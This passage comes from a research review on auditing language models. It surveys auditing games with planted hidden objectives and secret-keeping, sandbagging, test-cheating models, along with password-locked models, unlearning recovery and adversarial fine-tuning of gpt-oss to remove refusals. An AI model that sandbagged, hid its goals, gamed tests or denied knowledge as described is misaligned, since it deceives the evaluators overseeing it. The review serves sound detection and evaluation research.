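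Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which benchmark questions a model would get right. Adding information about propensities improved the average AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random question the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong. On benchmarks the classifier had seen, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmarks were mostly exams and reasoning tests, and they expect propensities to matter more when models carry out long tasks or deal with people. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

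### From copying to induction heads

Holtzman and colleagues use copying to show how a description of behaviour can guide work on the internals. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention*, Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues (2018) trained a 64-layer transformer to predict text one character at a time. They took a passage that mentioned Elizabeth and replaced her name with "zjakdmu bmijwxn", then used the invented name again 434 characters later. The model did not predict the "z", but given that letter it correctly predicted the rest of the name. When they restored "elizabeth" in the earlier text, the model could no longer predict the invented name, so it must have been copying the name from the prompt rather than reproducing it from training data.

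This result suggests a rule: when a sequence from earlier in the prompt starts to recur, the model predicts that it will continue as before. For example, given the prompt "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model predicts "sat". Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers do this using attention heads, units within a layer that each move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

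1. A head in the first layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "sat" now includes the information that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", a head in the next layer matches the current token against these records and picks out "sat".
3. The same head raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the head in the second layer an induction head. It also works on random tokens that repeat, where knowledge of English does not help.

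Weights are much harder to read in larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens and uses this definition to find them in larger transformers. The heads appeared at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

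Later studies found that copying also depends on components other than the heads that pass the behavioural test. In one model, the five heads that passed accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit from copying, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). A larger group, identified from the weights alone, included other heads that contributed to copying but had little effect individually. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the MLP block in the same layer as the strongest induction head could harm copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

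The word "copying" also covers more than one process. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, and models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Other heads were still copying whole words by meaning. Conversely, models with different internals can show the same behaviour. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component, which have far fewer induction heads than ordinary transformers but copy better. The rule about repeated sequences holds for both designs, so it can't be used to tell which mechanism a model uses.

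### Behaviour found in the weights first

Researchers sometimes examine a model's weights before they have described a behaviour. Elhage and colleagues made tables from the weights of a one-layer model, and when they read the largest entries, they noticed how much of the model was devoted to copying.

The same tables revealed mistakes that nobody was looking for. In a one-layer model, a head stores the link between "keep" and the current word separately from the link between "keep" and the next word. If it makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Anyone could confirm this with a few prompts and the log-probabilities, but few testers would think to try it. Elhage and colleagues did not establish how far such errors persist in larger models.

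Their work also shows that human categories can fit a model badly. Some heads helped to copy names that the model's vocabulary splits awkwardly. "Ralph" with a space in front was a single token, but without the space it became "R" and "alph". A reader would not think of these as different cases. In slightly larger models, some heads carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure whether to call this copying. Holtzman and colleagues expect familiar categories to remain useful because developers train models to imitate things that people understand. That is a good reason to expect many recognisable patterns, but the most important ones may not be among them.

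### Prompting as a scientific method

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends studying models through their inputs and outputs. It distinguishes prompt engineering, the search for wording that works best on a particular task, from prompt science, which uses prompts to discover and test regularities. The claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics problems belongs to prompt science, because an experiment could disprove it.

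Holtzman and Tan think that prompting is best at showing what a model does and why it might have learned to do it, while work on internals is best at showing how the model does it. One of their examples concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Researchers found that GPT-4 handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 much better than others. Those shifts are common on the internet, so the pattern of errors suggests where the ability came from. Researchers who studied the internals of small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, found that the models turned addition into rotation around a circle, which would have been hard to discover from correct sums alone.

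Critics object that prompts are brittle because a trivial change of wording can alter the reply. Holtzman and Tan answer that this sensitivity is itself evidence about what influences the model. Their answer works for a researcher studying how models respond to wording, but it is less help to a hospital or bank that needs to know in advance which harmless-looking change will cause a failure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, says that safety-critical uses require an understanding of the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

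Holtzman and Tan also claim that prompting has revealed capabilities nobody knew to look for, whereas interpretability has largely confirmed existing hypotheses. The "keep … in bay" errors are a small exception. Holtzman and Tan go further and suggest that if a task is hard to describe to a model, this is a strong sign that the model lacks the concepts it needs. Failed prompts are weak evidence that the concepts are missing, since a model may have them and be withholding the answer.

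Their case for prompting is compatible with access to weights. They let prompting studies use output probabilities, which many closed services don't provide, and they say that prompting experiments are easiest to test on open-weight models. In their view, researchers always study a model combined with a prompt and a method of choosing tokens. A user of a closed chat service who doesn't know the system prompt or the temperature therefore can't fully state the conditions under which a behaviour occurred.

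## Experiments with planted behaviours

When an investigator examines a model and finds nothing wrong, either the model is sound or the investigator missed something. To tell these apart, researchers train a model to misbehave in a chosen way, then ask investigators who don't know the behaviour to find it. They call this an auditing game, and they call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can mark every investigation as a success or a failure. They can also repeat the game with an extra tool or more access and measure the uplift, the improvement in the success rate.

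Planting a behaviour also defines what to look for, because researchers have to decide on something like the rules that Holtzman and colleagues ask for before training the model. However, planted behaviours are less realistic, and one added through brief extra training may be easier to find than one that emerged from a developer's full training process.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that rates replies during training, even when this made the replies worse for users. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

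This result doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well. Some of that data consisted of documents about the behaviour, so a team could have found the answer by searching for odd passages, without examining the model's internals. The comparison also included only one team without the weights. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

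Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an automated investigator that can play the same game many times, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the objective in 13% of single runs. It tended to fixate on early guesses, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to its success, which suggests that access to the weights helped beyond what the data search provided. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

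None of the four teams had the weights without the training data, which is the usual position of people who download an open-weight model.

### Recovering a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box methods on three kinds of model trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. The second followed encoded instructions, such as an instruction to reply in Polish. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. A small language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

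The most successful black-box methods changed who writes which part of the conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. This can reveal the secret if the model has learned to keep it only when speaking as the assistant.

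One white-box method, the logit lens, takes the model's state after an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the word vectors, as the model does after its last layer. This gives the words that the model would favour if it stopped there. Another method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few active features, each of which can have a label such as "words about women". Many active features are too common to be informative, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by their average activation multiplied by ln(1/d), where d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on half of all tokens scores 2 × ln 2 = 1.4, while one with an average activation of 1 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 9.2.

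On ordinary prompts, words from the logit lens and features from the autoencoder raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. The same kinds of information from the original model, before it learned the secret, mostly didn't help, which shows that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the black-box methods did better than the white-box ones. Prefilling and user persona sampling let the auditor identify the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The white-box tools also beat the baseline, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations often don't contain it. Almost nothing worked on direct questions about the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped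 noticeably.

An auditor who sees only one exchange can learn much less than a person who can keep talking to the model, and Cywiński and colleagues accept that a longer conversation might have revealed the secrets without any special tool. Their results show how the methods compare under tight limits, but not that an investigator would need any of them.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison and gave the investigator more room to explore. It planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, one invents citations about AI safety, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The 14 behaviours do not include deliberate underperformance,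 which investigators with black-box access had failed to detect in an earlier game.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each of the 14 behaviours, 56 in all. They planted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and then applied weaker or stronger training against confessing. They report that after the stronger training, the models confessed in response to only 1% to 2% of test prompts.

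The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under investigation over several turns, using its own system prompts, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The comparison covers 11,648 investigations, with 16 runs for each combination of model and configuration.

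The black-box tools included prefilling, user persona sampling and raw text completion, in which the model continues text with no chat format around it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of these in a plain form, where the investigator wrote every prompt itself, and a batch form, where a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated system that tests models for worrying behaviour.

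| Added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Two of the five white-box tools steered the model's activations, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of reply that prefilling produces. The other three were the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words.

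The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations. The four groups are equal in size, so the average change across all the models was close to zero.

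That average is a poor guide to any single tool, because steering towards honesty did so badly. If the five tools together made almost no difference and this one lost 13 points, the other four must have gained about three points on average. Activation oracles and the steering based on prefilling did best.

Some tools made a large difference on particular models. One of the document models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and succeed in 8 runs. With activation oracles, the investigator succeeded in 14. Some black-box tools also made a large difference, with 15 successful runs each for prefilling and text completion in batches.

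No white-box tool helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's staff. But when this model wrote the user's messages, the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried users from different companies and noticed the favouritism. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 on the conversation version.

Allowing ten guesses per run is generous, since nine can be wrong without penalty. Outside an experiment, false alarms take time to check and may lead people to distrust a sound model. For this or a similar reason, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models in their test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three planted saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. However, the saboteurs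 had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the search was easier than in AuditBench.

### From evidence to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by checking whether the tools' output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that passed this test did little to help the investigator. They call this discrepancy the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes for it.

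The investigator underused good tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch versions helped because they produced varied prompts without relying on the investigator's judgement.

Misleading output was another cause. A model steered towards honesty often produced confessions to faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's summaries drew the investigator's attention away from other possibilities. In runs where it read them, it sent about a third as many test prompts as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. The investigator identified a model with unusually strong concern for animal welfare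 in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri.

The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. It also misinterpreted black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described another model as growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator took it for sycophancy.

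These failures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may need less help from batch tools. Such investigators might also get more out of the white-box tools, so the low figures for those tools partly reflect the ability of the investigator used, Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Black-box tools that need more than a chat window

Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds tokens to a model and samples tokens from it. They note that this includes some non-standard functions, such as letting the model continue a half-written user message. Raw text completion is similar. A chat product wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and many closed products don't let customers remove the markers, write the start of the reply or make the model speak as the user. Someone who runs the model on their own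 machine can do all of these things without examining its activations.

AuditBench therefore supports access to weights more strongly than its labels suggest. Ordinary chat, which the paper compares to what most programming interfaces offer, had a success rate of 35.5%. The best tool reached 58.0%. Outsiders may need the weights to use that tool, but the developer could provide the same function without releasing them.

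Plain text completion gave no gain, so the 22.5-point gain depended on the batches. It isn't clear how much text completion contributed, because none of the 13 configurations sent ordinary chat messages in batches. Doing so might have narrowed the gap for users of a closed product.

The set-up was also unfavourable to white-box tools. The readings from the autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles always came from the same 50 general prompts, and the investigator couldn't choose other texts. If a model represents a secret only while using it, as Cywiński and colleagues found, general prompts will often miss behaviour that appears only in special contexts. AuditBench didn't test gradients or retraining either. It compares a set of tools, and anyone with the weights can combine the white-box ones with all the others.

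### Models that explain themselves

A white-box tool may look useful only because the researchers questioned the model poorly, when better questions would have revealed the behaviour without access to internals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to control for this in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For example, a rule might make the model break a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Every case has ten fields, such as the level of oversight or the time of the request, and each rule uses one to four of them.

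A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation. An automated investigator saw one model's decisions on ten cases, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict that model's decisions on new cases.

| Information for the investigator | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
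|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases and decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| The same, plus the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as using any white-box tool. When it did not, the only tools that reliably helped were based on gradients, which show how strongly each field pushes the model towards "yes" or "no". The best of these, relevance patching, added between three and five points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, a method for mapping the steps of a computation, did not reliably help.

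Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the scores each tool gave the fields. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. Which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. The logit lens therefore mostly showed which fields the model was reading, while relevance patching showed which ones it was using to decide.

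They also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. If an investigator already makes the best possible use of the model's replies and explanations, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the further information that its output gives about the model's next decision. I is mutual information, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the replies and explanations already contain everything that the tool shows, I is zero and the tool can't raise accuracy.

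Real investigators don't make the best possible use of what they have. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that was given only the ten cases and decisions, along with the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the fields. It averaged 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with false ones. On the latter it nearly matched relevance patching, without access to the internals. A good assumption about the form of the behaviour can therefore help about as much as the best white-box tool in this experiment. Gradients helped more when cases were scarce. With three cases instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points in both groups.

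### Traces of the training itself

The most serious objection to experiments with planted behaviours is that the planting may leave traces that a naturally trained model wouldn't have. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, where they had trained the secret-word and user-gender models on little besides the planted behaviour. White-box methods were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated conversations mixed in, and their published results come from these retrained models.

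Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied these marks in 33 model organisms built by several research groups. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts from the web and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's. In the toy model with the mushroom question, a state of (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (2, 3) afterwards gives a difference of (0, 2), which points towards the word "no". The researchers averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens, translated the averages into words, and used them to steer the model.

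One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The average difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

An automated investigator with this information and five test prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for one without the information but with 50 test prompts. It identified the details for 30% of the models with the information and 1% without it. This is among the largest advantages for white-box access in any experiment with planted behaviours, but it may have little relevance to finding natural ones. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking,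 a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, even when processing unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces.

Their method also requires the model as it was before fine-tuning. Outsiders may have that version of an open model if its developer publishes weights from several stages of training. With only one set of weights, they can't do the subtraction the method relies on.

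The objection applies to black-box tools too. In AuditBench, text completion in batches found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document models with the weaker training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits the training format, since those models had learned from plain documents. The invented users from Anthropic also resembled the training examples. If narrow fine-tuning makes planted behaviours unusually easy to find, it has probably inflated the success of both kinds of tool, and the difference between them could be larger or smaller for a natural behaviour.

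### One behaviour, many ways to train it

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their tests, this weakened the traces considerably, even with only one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject. But one model learned the planted facts less well, which would make any investigation harder.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in small open models: a set of eight false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training until the resulting models showed it about equally often, so any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk had to come from something other than its frequency.

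The differences were large, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to the next. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four, so it wasn't the dependable remedy that Minder and colleagues had found. Shuffling the order of training examples had little effect, so these differences were probably not due to chance.

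Szablewski and colleagues designed one version to resemble a natural behaviour more closely. OLMo 2's training data is public, so they could repeat part of its original training with some of the examples altered to contain the quirk. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret, and an automated investigator with activation oracles identified the quirk only 10.8% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues also trained another 96 models to imitate the replies of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles led to the right answer 16.3% of the time for these imitators, compared with 41.1% for models that had learned the quirk from the usual kinds of training.

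These results weaken the case for white-box tools but don't remove it. An investigator that only read replies to unrelated prompts almost never identified the quirks, while the white-box tools sometimes identified them from equally unrelated text. Examining a model's internals can therefore reveal a behaviour before anyone asks the question that triggers it. The strongest results again required a comparison with an earlier version of the model, and Szablewski and colleagues warn that many leading models have no natural counterpart to compare against. Their models have about a billion weights each, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

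Narrow training can also make a white-box tool look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined models from *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that some had lost part of their general ability. The *Pando* models without explanations scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens found the quirk more easily in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation does not establish a cause, but it gives a reason to doubt low scores as well as high ones. A damaged model may also be worse at explaining itself, which would put black-box methods at a disadvantage.

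Wang and colleagues then planted more realistic faults in Llama 3.1 8B. Some models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, others chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others gave Asian patients low doses. An automated investigator audited 163 of these models, with and without white-box tools. In both cases it could ask a model to reason step by step. Without the tools, it did best when the model mentioned the patient's sex, age or race in its reasoning. A sparse autoencoder, a refined version of the logit lens and steering towards honesty all helped it uncover the racial bias. But for the age bias, steering lowered its average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

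## Retraining a model to find out what it can do

AuditBench left out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Safety evaluators worry about this because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A low score on such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the prompt failed to bring it out, that the model refused to answer, or that it was sandbagging.

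Refusals are usually easy to recognise. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. The other explanations are harder to tell apart, because a wrong answer can look the same whether or not the model could have given the right one.

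*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability.

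Failed prompts can't rule out a capability, so evaluators also use fine-tuning. They train the model on a few correct answers and then ask it new questions of the same kind. A handful of worked problems can't teach a model chemistry, so if its score jumps from 30% to 70%, most of the knowledge was probably there already. If the score barely changes, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability. The test requires changing the weights, either directly or through a developer's fine-tuning service. People without either option can put worked examples in the prompt, but a model may still underperform, as Greenblatt and colleagues trained one of their models to do.

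### Unlocking hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning recovers hidden ability by building models that they knew had it. These password-locked models answered well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password and compared the results with how the models performed when given it.

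On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance in others too, even when each had its own password.

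The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model improved but stayed below their full ability, no matter how many examples they received. This is a problem for evaluators who suspect a model of hiding skills beyond their own, because they can't write good demonstrations of those skills.

Evaluators who can recognise a good answer but not produce one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model almost never solved a problem. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of including a correct one to reward.

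Greenblatt and colleagues created most of their locks by briefly retraining finished models, which may make the locks easy to undo. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. They could still be unlocked, but they had only 18 million weights.

### A contest between two teams

Recovering a hidden ability is different from identifying which models are hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both with two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models for the main game. Two underperformed unless the input contained a password, and three were honest. The blue team had to identify which were which. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, so that strange behaviour alone would not identify a sandbagger.

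The blue team had the weights throughout, but the rules limited what it could do with them. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes to activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models, using at most 16 demonstrations. It did not learn its first-phase results before starting the second phase. The table gives the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

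| Model | What it was | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model with inert extra layers | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5 per phase. The probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. The totals are therefore weak evidence about the methods, and the separate results for each method are more informative.

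Black-box methods did worst. Cedar had learned to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model. The blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Changing the prompt improved some honest models as much as the sandbaggers, and different models responded to different prompts. Yew looked suspicious mainly because the team expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

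Probes for deception gave consistently high readings on Cedar, which should have been a warning. But they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the readings. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the sandbaggers' weights. The best score across noise levels was about 9% above the starting score on tests where a model was underperforming, and about 4% above it on tests where it wasn't. That difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on.

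Training on a single correct solution from a test brought out both sandbaggers' full ability on that test. The blue team did this with Cedar during the game and changed its verdict as a result. It ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking test, where the researchers later found a gain of about 35 percentage points. But honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was a sandbagger.

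Retraining was therefore better at removing underperformance than at identifying its cause. Bad prompting and sandbagging can both produce a low score that rises after training. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is can use the higher score in either case, but one who wants to know whether a developer or a model has deceived them needs other evidence.

The kind of training also matters. In earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), training models to stop refusing harmful requests revealed locked abilities. Taylor and colleagues saw no improvement from this kind of training in any of their models, but they point out that earlier studies often used training examples closer to the test. They also warn that real sandbagging may be harder to remove than a password lock. Their study had one blue team and ten models, including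 those in a practice game, which they consider too few to estimate error rates.

For open-ended work such as research, good demonstrations may not exist. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) therefore explores a method that needs neither demonstrations nor retraining. It compares a model's ordinary replies with prefilled ones to find attention heads that may be responsible for the underperformance. Prefilling alone recovers part of the hidden ability, so some of the benefit doesn't require access to the model's internals.

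### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. A low score on a test of that knowledge afterwards may mean that the knowledge is gone or only that ordinary questions no longer elicit it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, examined 65 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that search for prompts and six that change activations or weights.

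The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Best prompt method | Best change to activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
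| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all of the knowledge, although most of it could still be recovered. Tamper attack resistance withstood retraining best, but the resulting model had trouble writing fluently, so its low score may be partly due to general damage. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models after such changes, measures general ability as well as harmfulness, which helps to detect such damage.

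The fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers, so the models could have learned some of the answers from them. This is unlikely to explain much of the recovery, because a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

Che and colleagues also tested whether retraining can reveal what a model might do in response to prompts that nobody has found yet. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt methods on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt method that the researchers running the other tests had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

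A score after fine-tuning is therefore a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but it isn't a guaranteed upper bound, and it may be far too high. With representation rerouting, no prompt method got past 28%, and a company that lets customers only send prompts might reasonably care more about that figure. For an open-weight release, the relevant figure is the 66% after fine-tuning, because anyone can retrain the model. Adding the results of changes to activations and weights modestly improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. All the unlearned models came from one original, so other models may behave differently.

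### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing requests and to improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity, and kept the resulting versions private.

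The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, especially with a web browser. On the questions about biological threats, its score rose from zero to above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest.

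In cybersecurity, training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, every model failed completely unless it received hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

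The study estimates what a capable attacker could have achieved with the methods of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data or better supporting software might have raised the scores. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models used for comparison, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. Outsiders can now repeat such tests because they have the weights, but they lack OpenAI's internal training software and may lack its budget.

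### Existing ability or new learning

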